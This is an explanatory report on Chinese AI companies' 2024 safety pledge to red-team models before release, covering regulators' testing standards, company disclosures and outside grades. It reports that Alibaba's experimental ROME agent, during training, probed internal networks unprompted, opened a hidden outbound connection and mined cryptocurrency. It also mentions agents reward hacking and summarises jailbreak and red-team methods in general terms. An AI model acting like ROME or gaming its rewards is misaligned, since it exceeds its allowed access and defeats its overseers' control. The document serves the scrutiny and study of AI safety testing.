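# The pledge by Chinese AI companies to safety-test and red-team their models

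## What did the companies promise to test, and when?

In December 2024, seventeen Chinese technology companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and DeepSeek, made six voluntary promises called the AI Safety Commitments. The second, the testing commitment, is to test AI models for safety before release by red teaming, in which people or programs try to make a model behave harmfully. The commitment covers only testing, so a company can keep it without publishing its results, and a model that has been through every test may still be unsafe.

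### The alliance and the signatories

The Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA), a Chinese industry body, launched the commitments on 24 December 2024, according to *AI Safety in China #19* (2025), a newsletter from Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise that works on AI safety. AIIA works with the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, and CAICT drafted the commitments, according to its *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), a report on AI safety governance.

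Singer (2025) argues in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, an article for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, that this gives the promises more weight than a trade association could give them. As a precedent, he cites the recommendations and self-discipline pledge that AIIA working groups under CAICT officials wrote in 2019 and 2020. The government later based its rules for recommendation algorithms and deepfakes on these documents.

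The English copy of the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024) lists the signatories under company names that few outsiders would recognise. The young language-model companies on the list are DeepSeek (listed as "Beijing DeepQuest"), MiniMax (Shanghai Xiyu Technology), 01.AI (Beijing Zero One Everything) and Zhipu AI. The large platforms are Alibaba, its affiliate Ant Group, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent and Beijing Volcano Engine, the cloud business of TikTok's owner, ByteDance. Older AI and security firms also signed (iFlytek, SenseTime, Megvii, 4Paradigm and 360), as did China Mobile and the AI subsidiary of China Telecom. Moonshot AI, which develops the Kimi models, was not among the first seventeen signatories. By January 2026, CAICT counted 22.

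The companies' other five commitments are to set up safety teams and risk management, protect training and user data, secure the infrastructure that models run on, be more open about their models, and do research on frontier safety.

### The wording of the testing commitment

In the English copy, the crucial sentence about red teaming has no main verb, but a later Chinese text helps clarify it. In July 2025, CAICT and its partners published an extended version of the promises, the *中国人工智能安全承诺框架* (2025) (the 2025 framework), in Chinese and English. Its English testing clause differs from the 2024 one in only a few small words, so its Chinese text is a good guide to what the companies signed, though it doesn't prove the original wording. Translated literally, the Chinese sentence is a promise to use professional simulation-testing teams to red-team AI models before releasing or updating them.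 The promised act is therefore red teaming itself, whereas the English copy uses the looser phrase "rigorously test".

The testers are specialists in simulated attack. Neither language version of the pledge requires them to come from outside the company, so an in-house team is enough.

The red-teaming sentence covers AI models of any size or capability. The next sentence gives priority to large models. Companies are to test their safety and reliability, focusing on general understanding, reasoning and decision-making, and on performance in fields such as industry, education, healthcare, finance and law. That description clearly covers a medical assistant that recommends a wrong dose, but it covers a chatbot that explains how to grow a pathogen only if the red team thinks to look for it. The stated aims of the testing include better performance as well as safety and reliability, so a company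 could count much of its ordinary quality control towards the promise.

CAICT's *人工智能风险治理报告* (2024), a guide for companies published in the month of the launch, shows what CAICT understood by red teaming. A red team imitates the strategies and techniques of real attackers. It searches source code and third-party libraries for vulnerabilities and back doors, and it attacks the model with manipulative prompts, known back-door triggers and inputs altered to cause errors, while a "blue team" defends the system. By January 2026 CAICT was also describing attacks that try to extract private information, get round ethical rules or break through content red lines, with special attention to weaknesses that appear only over several turns of conversation or when text and images are mixed. This guidance is only advice, and the commitment sets no minimum, so a signatory could try fifty hostile prompts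 and call that red teaming.

### Before release, and after

The companies promised to red-team a new model before the public gets access to it. Because the commitment covers testing "prior to their release or update", a company that revises a model already in service must also test the new version before releasing it. But the commitment doesn't define an update, and it doesn't require further testing of a model that stays the same. If users found new ways around a model's safeguards during a year of use, its developer would not have to red-team it again until the next version.

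Two other commitments fill part of this gap. The first of the six, on risk management, commits the companies to managing risks "throughout the entire AI development and deployment life cycle". Deployment continues after release, so signatories have accepted some duty to monitor models in use. But they may choose how, and reading user complaints would arguably be enough. The fourth commitment, on infrastructure, contains the document's only recurring tests, "regular and dynamic security penetration tests". A penetration tester tries to break into the servers and software around a model, so a clean result is no evidence about whether the model itself will write malware on request.

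In its guide from the same month, CAICT made two recommendations that do not appear in the testing commitment it had drafted. It advised companies to monitor continuously, because new attacks keep appearing and testing misses many of them, and it suggested that they bring in outside help to test the safety of models already in use.

Whether testing happens before or after release matters most for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. A company that runs a model on its own servers can tighten the filters or withdraw the model. It can do neither to copies that others have downloaded, which remain usable even if it later finds a problem or releases an update. Post-release testing can still lead to a public warning, a safer successor or a better-guarded version on the company's own service, but only pre-release testing can keep a dangerous version out of circulation. The signatories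 promised "appropriate safety measures for open-source initiatives" but gave no detail. CAICT concedes that simple back-end safeguards are hard to apply to open-source models, and that firms building on someone else's model can do little more than add guardrails afterwards.

### What the promise leaves out

The testing commitment does not mention frontier risks, which are large-scale dangers from the most capable models, such as help with biological or cyber attacks or loss of human control. The sixth commitment comes closest, with a promise to research and assess "uncontrollable elements" in AI agents and robots. The pledge sets no pass mark, so companies choose their own risk baselines, and nothing requires them to hold back a model that fails. Under the transparency commitment, they promise to disclose their safety measures and their models' limits, but not their test results.

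The pledge also sets no penalty for companies that break it, but CAICT has followed up with signatories. According to Concordia AI, it asked them to report by 15 March 2025 on matters such as their safety teams and evaluation datasets. Eighteen companies disclosed their practices in July 2025. Concordia AI sees the follow-up as a sign of serious intent.

A voluntary pledge depends on its signatories' goodwill, so the missing penalty is unremarkable, and a voluntary American accord has none either. The other omissions were avoidable. In the American accord, signed at the White House in September 2026, heads of technology companies named cyber, biological and chemical risks that they would monitor and agreed to bring in independent outside reviewers, according to 央视新闻's *多家美科技企业签署人工智能安全自律协议* (2026), a report from China's state broadcaster.

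The closer comparison is with the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, or Seoul commitments, of May 2024. Sixteen companies from several countries signed at first, and Zhipu was the only Chinese developer of frontier models among them. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* reported that they promised to publish frameworks for measuring their models' risks, and PYMNTS reported that they also promised to avoid models whose risks they could not adequately mitigate. CAICT knew the commitments well enough to summarize them in its December 2024 guide, including the promise to set risk thresholds and to pause development and deployment when the risk is too great. A test under the Seoul commitments therefore has a consequence, at least on paper, because the company compares the result with a threshold it set beforehand. A company that finds a serious problem in testing can still release the model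 without breaking the letter of the Chinese testing commitment. MLex (2025) reported in February that MiniMax and 01.AI had also joined the Seoul commitments, so three of the seventeen companies that signed the Chinese pledge have made both sets of promises.

Singer stresses how much the two texts have in common, and thinks that the Seoul text directly inspired the Chinese one. He describes both as promises of red teaming to identify severe threats. That is generous to the Chinese text, since its testing commitment leaves open what the red team should look for. He does acknowledge that the Seoul text centres on red lines for frontier risks, while the Chinese companies promised more on data security, infrastructure and open source. He suggests a possible reason for the difference, though he cites no official for it. He writes that China wants AI to lift growth, and that red lines could look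 too restrictive when the government is keen to show that it will not overregulate, after its crackdown on technology companies in the COVID years. This explanation does fit the fields on the Chinese list, which are much more important as markets for AI than as sources of catastrophe.

### The 2025 framework

Yu Xiaohui, the head of CAICT and secretary-general of AIIA, presented the 2025 framework in Shanghai on 26 July with representatives of Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and another government think tank. They issued it in the name of the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of universities, state-backed laboratories and think tanks. The published text includes no list of companies.

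The testing clause barely changed. The drafters added frontier risks to the sixth commitment, which now includes a promise to assess how people might misuse AI in frontier fields and to prevent misuse in "high-risk scenarios". This presumably covers biological and cyber attacks, though the drafters did not name them. They also dropped the 2024 passage about uncontrollable elements in agents and robots. As written, the framework is therefore stronger on misuse but weaker on loss of control. A new seventh commitment, on international cooperation, includes sharing experience in risk assessment.

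The more practical change is CAICT's announcement, alongside the *中国人工智能安全承诺框架*, that it would work with signatories on "testing and verification" as well as disclosure. Such outside checks would supply much of what the 2024 text lacks. In January 2026, however, CAICT still described them as a future way to make sure that what companies disclose is true.

### The tests that Chinese rules already require

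Chinese companies already had to test their models before any of them signed the pledge. In *AI Policy in China*, a 2024 talk, Ng explained that binding rules require developers to register generative AI services with the government and to carry out a safety self-assessment as part of registration. This registration, or filing, applies to services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people. CAICT counted 252 generative AI products that had completed it by November 2024, a month before the commitments launched.

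The method for the assessment is now in a national standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), in force since 1 November 2025. The standard is voluntary in form, but its drafters wrote it to support filing, and it grew out of a technical document of February 2024 that companies already followed for their self-assessments. DeepSeek, Baidu, MiniMax, 01.AI, iFlytek, Ant Group and China Mobile all helped to draft it. A provider builds three banks of questions, refreshes them at least monthly and draws samples from them:

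| Question bank | Minimum size | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that may draw out harmful content | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% of answers free of all 31 listed risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | Refuses no more than 5% |

The last question bank catches models that pass by refusing everything. It includes questions on China's political system, history and culture. Of the 31 risks, eight are violations of "socialist core values", including subversion, separatism, terrorism, pornography and false information, and nine are kinds of discrimination. The others include commercial wrongs, violations of personal rights, and inaccurate or useless answers in sensitive services such as medical and financial information. These services overlap with the fields in the testing commitment.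 The list does not explicitly include help with biological or cyber attacks, or loss of human control. Ng noted in 2024 that there were no concrete requirements for such tests yet, but that regulators could add them to the self-assessment if they became concerned.

The standard's requirements after release are in some respects more demanding than the pledge's. Providers must monitor inputs continuously for attacks, evaluate the model regularly and reassess it after important updates. In a note to the English translation of the standard, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology says it is unclear how far the authorities can enforce the stricter measures, given the fierce competition and fast pace of releases in China.

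A signatory's safety assessment before launch may only show that it complied with rules older than the pledge, so testing done for filing is not by itself evidence that the pledge changed anything. Readers can look for a difference where the pledge goes further than those rules: attacks by a skilled red team in addition to a fixed question bank, tests before an update as well as after it, and tests of models that a company releases as weights without offering a public service in China.

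## What have the signatories disclosed about their testing?

In July 2025, eighteen companies, including DeepSeek, published 43 descriptions of how they were keeping the AI Safety Commitments. CAICT, which collected the descriptions on a public website, says they cover topics including safety-team structures, risk-management plans, risk baselines, red-teaming methods and emergency procedures. Its list does not include test results. Describing a red-teaming method tells the public how a company tests, but not which model it tested, how often the attacks worked or what it fixed afterwards.

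### The joint disclosure

CAICT's January 2026 report counts 43 descriptions from eighteen companies, which it does not name. That is an average of about 2.4 per company, and the descriptions cover all six commitments. If they were divided evenly among the commitments, only about seven would concern testing. Twenty-two companies had signed by the time of the report, so at least four signatories did not take part, though some of them may have signed after the exercise.

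CAICT had hoped for more detail. It had asked companies about their evaluation datasets and encouraged them to share their methods for evaluating risk. According to Concordia AI, CAICT pointed them to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out the dangerous capabilities each company will test for and how it will respond if it finds them. CAICT's summary of the companies' July disclosures does not mention datasets. Keeping test questions private is reasonable, because a developer could train a model to pass them. But without at least a sample, an outsider can't tell whether a red team tested for serious risks, such as help with nerve agents, or only for minor ones, such as offensive jokes.

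Outsiders also cannot assume that anyone has checked the descriptions. CAICT treats verification as future work and suggests using controlled test environments and cooperating with third parties. It cites a pilot in Singapore that tested AI systems from companies in several countries under a shared framework. The organisers published a report on common problems and good practice.

Even accurate results would be hard to compare. CAICT concedes that the industry has not agreed on test methods, datasets or measures, and that companies differ widely in their ability to test. If one signatory reported that 5% of attacks succeeded and another reported 10%, the second company's rate might be higher only because it hired better attackers.

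CAICT and AIIA have a benchmark that could serve as a shared standard, the AI Safety Benchmark. More than 30 organisations took part in it, and it has over a million test items and more than 20 methods of attack. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who translates Chinese writing on AI in his newsletter ChinAI, checked three Chinese safety benchmarks and found that only this one seemed to get regular updates, though they covered less over time. The first edition, in April 2024, had categories such as "appeal for power", while the update for the first quarter of 2025 covered only hallucination, when models state falsehoods as fact.

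### DeepSeek's safety report on R1

DeepSeek has gone further than describing its methods. It published a safety evaluation of its R1 reasoning model with the Nature version of *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). R1's weights had been public since January 2025, so people were already running their own copies when the evaluation came out. DeepSeek may still have run the tests before releasing the weights, since the publication date does not establish when the testing took place.

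The evaluation has four parts, along with a description of the filters on DeepSeek's own service:

- a comparison with other leading models on six public safety benchmarks
- tests with DeepSeek's in-house questions, sorted by type of risk
- tests of the model's safety in different languages
- attempts to jailbreak the model, meaning to talk it out of its safeguards

The public benchmark results are the easiest to check, because anyone with the weights can rerun the tests. The in-house questions may suit DeepSeek's users better, but those results are harder for outsiders to verify. The jailbreak tests come closest to the red teaming in the pledge, since they measure how the model behaves when someone is trying to bypass its safeguards.

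DeepSeek reports R1's results both with and without its "risk control system", the filters it runs around the model on its official service. Reporting both is useful because the filters don't come with the downloaded weights, so the results without them are the relevant ones for R1 as an open-weight release. Those results aren't comparable with competitors' scores, because DeepSeek tested other companies' models together with whatever external filters those companies use.

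DeepSeek acknowledges in the same section that open release creates a risk of misuse, yet none of the four parts is devoted to frontier risks. Safety benchmarks may well include questions about weapons, but they usually check whether a model refuses. A frontier-risk test has the harder task of measuring how much the model could help a capable attacker once the refusals are gone. For open-weight models, this matters more than whether the model refuses, since users can retrain a downloaded model to stop refusing.

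DeepSeek has also published evaluations of answer quality. An appendix to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) compares search answers from V4-Pro with those from the older V3.2 model. On 96 questions asking for opinions and evaluations, V4-Pro gave the better answer 30 times and V3.2 eight times, and they tied on the other 58. This comparison doesn't show whether V4 is safe, though a generous reading of the pledge could count it as testing.

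DeepSeek's safety work has since extended to agents, which carry out tasks rather than just answer questions. In October 2026, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* covered the company's methods for mitigating reward hacking, in which an agent scores well without doing what its developers wanted. This work is more relevant to concerns about loss of control than a benchmark of harmful questions is, although a test is needed to show how much reward hacking remains after the methods are applied.

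### Zhipu and the delayed weights

Zhipu, which now trades internationally as Z.ai, is the clearest case of a signatory changing a release because of a risk. In August 2026 it presented GLM-5.3 but delayed releasing the weights because the model's strong hacking skills posed a cybersecurity risk, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

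Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, which runs much of the world's computing infrastructure, and in widely used VMware and Apache projects. The company presented the model as a help to defenders and offered to scan open-source projects for bugs. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, had already used the earlier GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in after the safeguards on leading American models stopped them from helping.

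Zhipu also admitted that it could not control how people modified the model once the weights were public. Delaying their release is therefore useful if defenders can use the model first, because they can repair some of the flaws it finds before attackers have an unrestricted copy. But the benefit depends on how quickly defenders install the repairs, and the delay does not make the weights safer.

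The testing commitment did not require any of this, and Zhipu has also signed the stricter Seoul commitments, so the delay can't be attributed to the Chinese pledge alone.

Zhipu has been relatively open in other ways. It answered the 2025 safety survey run by the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, while DeepSeek did not (*Indicator FLI AI Safety Index Survey Engagement*, 2025). Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta didn't answer either, so not answering is poor evidence that a company does no testing.

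### Alibaba, Baidu and the other signatories

Two official accounts, CAICT's January 2026 report and a notice issued on 6 July 2026 by the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, credit other signatories with specific safety measures. The Beijing law firm Merits & Tree summarises the notice in its monthly digest of AI law, *人工智能月刊* (2026). Neither account is disinterested, since Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and China Mobile all helped CAICT with its report, and the regulator was announcing the success of its own campaign.

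In the table, the entries for Ant Group, iFlytek and Tencent come from CAICT and the rest from the regulator.

| Company | Measure | What it protects or checks |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Digital-fingerprint matching and keyword blocking | Content on its services |
| Ant Group | Filters that classify a user's intent, mood and topic | Answers from its assistant Zhixiaobao |
| DeepSeek | Algorithms that detect anomalies | Data it collects and prepares |
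| Huawei | Checks on filing and on labels for AI content | Other companies' apps in its app store |
| iFlytek | Code audits and penetration tests | Its training platform, model interfaces and web back end |
| MiniMax | Detection and blocking of malicious use | Attempts to write viruses and phishing software |
| Tencent | A scanner for known vulnerabilities | About 30 kinds of AI software component |
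| Zhipu | A review model for several kinds of media | Content such as text and images |

Only the iFlytek and Tencent entries describe tests, and both companies tested the software around a model. iFlytek looked for ways to get into its systems without permission, for instance by inserting commands into a database query. This is good evidence that the company is working on the fourth commitment, which covers infrastructure, but not that it has red-teamed its models.

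Alibaba's entry is about filtering. Fingerprint matching recognises copies of material already identified as harmful, so it is weak against anything new. Keyword blocking has a similar weakness. CAICT describes it as a basic guardrail for obviously harmful requests and says companies should add software that recognises intent. CAICT also reports that Alibaba manages risk throughout a product's life and has set compliance points for personal information, content, model security and intellectual property. These points are headings for an internal check, and CAICT gives no model, attack method or failure rate for them.

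These accounts contain even less about Baidu. The regulator did not credit Baidu with any particular measure, but this means little because the regulator was only giving examples. In July 2025 Baidu joined Huawei, the security company 360 and nine other organisations in publishing the *人工智能安全治理白皮书* (2025), a white paper on AI safety governance. Such joint guidance can show that a company takes part in the safety debate, but it can't replace test results for Baidu's own Ernie models.

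CAICT recommends red teaming by specialists and explains what they should attack, but names no Chinese company that does it. Its example of limits on frontier risks comes from OpenAI, and its examples of tests for whether models deceive their developers come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Apollo Research, a British safety organisation. CAICT had been collecting the signatories' own accounts for months, so it would presumably have cited a strong Chinese example if it had one. However, this inference rests on a few pages of examples, and companies may do work that they do not want to publicise.

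Precise figures exist for some related activities. Ant Group's technology arm reported over 98% accuracy for a tool that detects faked faces in financial services. Toutiao, a news platform owned by ByteDance, said it had blocked more than 930,000 pieces of low-quality AI content in 2024. Both figures concern the policing of AI output in circulation, not how often a signatory's own language model produces something dangerous.

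### Work on models already in use

Most of the measures the regulator praised operate after a model's release. MiniMax's comes closest to addressing a frontier risk, because it aims to stop customers from using AI to write malicious software. Because MiniMax runs its model as a service, it can see an attack in progress and cut it off. DeepSeek's measure works much earlier, when the company is gathering and cleaning data, so it can't catch a new jailbreak in a finished model.

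The regulator gave no success rates for any of these measures, only totals for the whole campaign, which began in April 2026. By July the authorities had acted against more than 14,000 AI products, including websites, apps and agents, and removed over six million pieces of illegal content and nine open-source datasets. MLex's *China removes 14,000 illegal AI products in nationwide cleanup* (2026) carried the same figures in English. In the next phase the authorities acted against a further 5.6 million posts, 49,000 accounts and 2,400 apps, according to OECD's *China Cracks Down on Harmful AI-Generated Content* (2026). These totals depend on how hard the authorities looked as well as how much there was to find. They also combine signatories' products with everyone else's, so they can't show whether the pledge is working.

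The campaign's targets also shape what companies monitor. In the first phase, the regulator targeted unregistered models, weak content filters, poisoned data and missing labels on AI-generated material. In the second, it turned to false information, violent or vulgar content, impersonation, harm to minors and paid online manipulation. A company that wants to satisfy the regulator therefore has good reason to invest in content moderation, and much less reason to publish a study of whether its model could help plan a biological attack.

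CAICT is building a database of AI vulnerabilities found by outsiders, with rules for how security firms and independent hackers report them and how to judge their value. It could usefully supplement the companies' own monitoring, because a new jailbreak found in one model may well work on several. CAICT says that knowledge of such flaws is currently scattered among companies, with no common procedure for reporting, assessing and repairing them. One signatory can therefore fix a weakness while another keeps serving a model that has it.

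Companies are also changing how they organise this work. ByteDance, whose cloud business is a signatory, had a new safety department by October 2026, according to Concordia AI. Such a department can give testers more authority over a release, but this depends on its powers, especially the power to delay a launch, and organisation charts seldom show those.

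## How do outside reviewers rate the companies' testing?

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) gave three signatories, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Zhipu (listed as Z.ai), an F for how they assess their models' risks. These grades bear only indirectly on the Chinese pledge, the AI Safety Commitments, because the index has an indicator for the Seoul commitments but none for the pledge. Its reviewers also looked for published tests of frontier risks, and the pledge's testing commitment requires neither publication nor tests of that kind.

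### The grades

For the July 2026 edition, the institute's staff gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June, from public documents and a 35-question survey. They sorted it under 37 indicators in six domains and gave it to seven outside experts, who graded the companies against a fixed standard. Each expert graded only the domains in their field and decided how to weight the indicators. The institute averaged the experts' grades for each domain, then averaged the six domains for the overall grade. Risk assessment, the domain closest to the testing commitment, counts for only a sixth of it.

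| Company | Overall, Winter 2025 | Overall, Summer 2026 | Risk Assessment | Current Harms | Safety Frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | C+ | B- | B- |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C+ | C | C |
| Meta | D | D+ | D+ | D- | C- |
| Z.ai | D | D- | F | C- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | F | C- | D- |
| xAI | D | F | D- | F | D |
| DeepSeek | D | F | F | D- | F |
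| Mistral | Not graded | F | F | F | F |

The other three domains are existential safety, governance and information sharing. None of the three Chinese companies scored above a D in any of them.

The Future of Life Institute grades companies on Risk Assessment, where an F means "no credible assessment" and a D means fragmented and weak assessments. It also grades them on Current Harms, which covers how their models do on outside safety benchmarks and what has gone wrong in use. Z.ai and Alibaba got a C- in Current Harms, above Meta and xAI. So a company's models can behave tolerably well even when it has published almost nothing about how it tested them.

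DeepSeek and Z.ai both scored lower than in Winter 2025, but that is weak evidence that their testing got worse. Of the eight companies in both editions, four scored lower and only Meta scored higher. The institute also added two indicators, on safety incidents and military use, and a new reviewer joined the panel.

### What the reviewers had to go on

The grading sheets show what the Future of Life Institute found for each company's flagship model. Here are the three Chinese companies beside OpenAI, which two reviewers praised for covering the broadest range of risks:

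| Indicator | DeepSeek V4 | Z.ai GLM-5 | Alibaba Qwen 3.5 Max | OpenAI GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | Nothing published | One hacking score, no risk assessment | Nothing published | Biology and chemistry, hacking, AI research, deception |
| Techniques for drawing out hidden abilities | Nothing published | Nothing published | Nothing published | Repeated attempts, tools, versions that refuse less |
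| Trials of how far the model helps people do harm | Nothing published | Nothing published | Nothing published | Nothing published |
| Independent review of the company's own tests | Nothing published | Nothing published | Nothing published | Nothing published |
| Outside testing before release | No public mention | None commissioned | No public mention | British and American government institutes, and other specialists |
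| Payments for finding flaws in model behaviour | No public scheme | No public scheme | No public scheme | $25,000 for a jailbreak that defeats all five biology questions |

No company in the index had published a trial with human subjects for its current flagship model, or an independent review of its tests, so the gap between the Chinese companies and the leaders comes from the other four rows.

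Z.ai was the only one of the three to answer the survey, so its entries are the best evidence of what a Chinese company does rather than what it publishes. It said it had commissioned no outside testing before release. The pledge allows this, because an in-house red team can satisfy it. According to the sheets, Z.ai released the same version of GLM-5 that had been through its final round of safety evaluations. If that is right, Z.ai tested the model before release, but it didn't say what the tests covered or how GLM-5 performed.

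The hacking score in the table is 43.2% on CyberGym, a benchmark that measures whether a model can find vulnerabilities in real open-source software. The institute did not count this as risk assessment, presumably because Z.ai reported it as an achievement and drew no conclusion about whether the model was safe to release. Z.ai did draw such a conclusion in August, when it held back the weights of GLM-5.3, but that was too late to affect the grades.

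The sheets contain less about testing after release. Z.ai has a Safety Center with at least ten technical staff, who work on product safety, including preventing jailbreaks. None of the three companies has a public bug bounty, a scheme that pays outsiders to report flaws. The pledge doesn't ask for one, but outsiders need some way to report what they find, as an episode at DeepSeek shows. Researchers at the security company Wiz found a DeepSeek database open to anyone, with over a million records that included users' chats. DeepSeek had no security contact, so the researchers sent mass emails and guessed at LinkedIn profiles. Someone closed the database within about half an hour, though DeepSeek never replied. The flaw was in DeepSeek's infrastructure, but anyone who had found a dangerous jailbreak would have had the same trouble reaching the company.

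The Future of Life Institute mistakenly prints survey answers under Alibaba's name, though Alibaba did not return the survey. The answers are probably Z.ai's, since the reviewers credited Z.ai with good incident-response infrastructure. They describe a 24-hour incident team, an emergency drill in the past year and the ability to restore an earlier model worldwide within 12 hours. The answers are useful evidence of preparation for trouble after release, though restoring an earlier model would not affect copies of GLM-5 that have already been downloaded.

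### Alibaba's runaway agent

The reviewers credited Alibaba with being more open than its peers about its models' tendency towards misalignment, meaning behaviour that conflicts with what the developer wants. The credit came under Current Harms, not Risk Assessment, and probably refers to an incident with an experimental agent called ROME.

During a routine training run, ROME began probing Alibaba's internal networks without being told to. It opened a hidden connection from an Alibaba Cloud machine to an outside address and diverted computing power to mining cryptocurrency. Alibaba's researchers described this in their paper on ROME, and the reviewers thought the company had handled it properly.

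This disclosure is good evidence of candour, as few companies anywhere have published anything so awkward about their own models, but it is much weaker evidence of testing. The research team had not been looking for the behaviour. A firewall flagged unusual outbound traffic, which kept coinciding with particular periods of training. The Future of Life Institute found no published test for scheming or misalignment for Qwen 3.5 Max, although a company that has seen one agent act outside its task has an unusually strong reason to run such tests on the next model.

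### Why an F is not a broken promise

The institute relies mainly on what companies choose to publish, and it has to assume that their reports are true. It concedes that relying on published information makes it hard to tell poor transparency from poor practice. A company that tested thoroughly but published nothing would get the same F as one that did not test. This matters more for the Chinese companies than for the leaders, because Z.ai was the only Chinese company to supply anything beyond the public record.

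The focus on current flagships also hurts DeepSeek, which received an F even though its safety evaluation of R1 was public well before the deadline. The reviewers were grading the risk assessment of V4, for which the institute found nothing comparable. The criticism is fair for V4, since the pledge covers every new model.

The dangerous-capability sheets cover biological and chemical weapons, hacking, automated AI research, scheming and manipulation, none of which the testing commitment mentions. A company could therefore keep the promise in full by red-teaming its model for bad medical advice and leaks of private data before every release, and still get an F. One of the institute's reviewers thought that the companies' usual definition of dangerous capabilities was too narrow and neglected harms that are already killing people. On that view, the pledge's coverage of fields such as healthcare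 is a strength, although it does not replace checking whether a model can help someone make a weapon.

Binding Chinese rules still do not require companies to test whether their models could escape human control, according to the Future of Life Institute's summary for the reviewers. Official guidance from 2025, the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, calls for regular tests of this kind. It has no legal force, but the institute notes that Chinese companies often adjust to such guidance before it becomes law. The companies therefore have less excuse for the lack of published tests in 2026 than they had when they signed the pledge.

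The pledge counted toward the grades in one domain, Safety Frameworks, where reviewers judged documents such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. None of the three Chinese companies has published such a document, but they got a little credit for signing safety commitments. One reviewer dismissed such commitments as generic.

In the sheets for that domain, the institute quotes parts of the Chinese pledge "just for reference". From the testing commitment, it quotes the sentence about evaluating reasoning and performance in fields such as finance and law, but leaves out the promise to red-team models before release, which is the part of the pledge most relevant to testing. In the row on finding unknown risks, it lists OpenAI's red teaming and marks the Chinese companies "not applicable". The reviewers therefore graded these companies without seeing the red-teaming promise on the sheets. Including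 it might not have changed the grades much, because a promise to red-team is not evidence that a company has done so.

The institute is also an advocacy organisation that aims to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Its priorities show in its choice of indicators, one of which is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit developing superintelligence. This does not obviously count against Chinese companies, since Z.ai's chief executive signed the call and no other company in the index had a signature from its leadership. The indicator belongs to Information Sharing, so it can't explain the Fs in Risk Assessment. One of the panel's seven experts, Yi Zeng, heads an AI safety institute in Beijing and is among the leaders of the network that issued the 2025 framework.

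A more serious limit is that the index covers only three of the 22 signatories. It has no grades for Baidu, Tencent, Huawei, MiniMax or ByteDance's cloud business, and there is no reason to assume they would score the same. The institute chose companies mainly for the capability of their models, not to represent the signatories.

### Have the signatories kept their other promises?

Outside reviewers have judged the companies' good faith differently depending on what they examined. Concordia AI saw CAICT's follow-up early on as a sign of serious intent, but that view was about CAICT, the organisation collecting the companies' reports. The companies had not yet disclosed anything, so Concordia AI's view is not a finding that they had tested their models.

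Singer and two co-authors were more critical in *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, published in AI Frontiers in October 2025. They wrote that compliance with the Seoul commitments was patchy around the world and that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled them, but they did not assess each company separately. The Future of Life Institute's evidence supports their claim in Zhipu's case, since by June 2026 Zhipu still had not published the safety framework it had promised. Neither had Mistral, a French company, so the failure is not unique to Chinese companies. The institute did not assess the other two Chinese signatories, MiniMax and 01.AI.

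Two years after the Seoul summit, Zhipu had not published the framework it promised there. This doesn't show that Zhipu has broken the Chinese pledge, which doesn't require one, but it is relevant to how much trust that pledge deserves. A promise to publish a framework is one of the easiest for outsiders to check, and they have no comparable way to check whether a company red-teamed a model in private.

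The commentary in AI Frontiers contrasts the companies with the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institution. In July 2025 the laboratory and Concordia AI published a detailed framework for managing frontier risks, along with test results for Chinese and foreign models. Chinese researchers evidently have the expertise to run such tests and are free to publish the results. This makes it harder to defend the companies' silence by saying that they lack the methods or that officials would disapprove.

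### Did DeepSeek stay out of the 2025 framework?

Singer and his co-authors also described DeepSeek as conspicuously absent from a "second round" of commitments, meaning the 2025 framework. Its absence would be a bad sign if DeepSeek had declined to renew its promises after seven months. A reader of the article called this description highly misleading. The reader said that the framework was only AIIA's plan for future work, so no company had signed it yet, and that DeepSeek had just disclosed how it was carrying out the original commitments.

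CAICT's account supports the reader on the main point. The published framework lists no companies, and DeepSeek's disclosure that same month makes a quiet withdrawal seem unlikely. Singer and his co-authors may have known of companies that endorsed the framework at its launch, but AI Frontiers names none.

The reader overstates the framework by calling it a work plan. The framework consists of promises, and CAICT set out the plan for future work in the accompanying announcement.

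In its sheets, the Future of Life Institute lists DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba as signatories to the July 2025 framework, but explains underneath that they signed CAICT's commitments in 2024. The institute seems to have treated the two documents as one, so its sheets don't settle whether the companies signed the framework.

Whether DeepSeek joined the newer pledge makes little difference to its commitments on testing, because it had already signed a nearly identical clause in 2024. By staying out, it would mainly avoid the newer promise on misuse in high-risk scenarios, and the reviewers found nothing published on that subject for V4.

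## What have tests of the released models found?

Outside testers have found that signatories' models often help with harmful requests, especially those for attack code. In July 2025 CAICT rated 11 of 15 coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu as medium or high risk. A year later, an American government centre found that Zhipu's GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious hacking requests but never refused to work on exploits, programs that take advantage of software flaws.

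### What a test by outsiders can show

The testing commitment covers what a company does before release, but outsiders see only the released model. If the model does badly, its developer may have skipped testing, tested poorly, or found the problem and released the model anyway. Only skipping the tests clearly breaks the pledge, because it sets no minimum for testing and no pass mark.

A bad result is the strongest evidence against a developer when the test was easy to run. A professional red team would almost certainly try the jailbreaks that circulate publicly, so if those work on a model, its developer probably had a weak red team or none, or accepted the risk. A failure against a new kind of attack is much weaker evidence.

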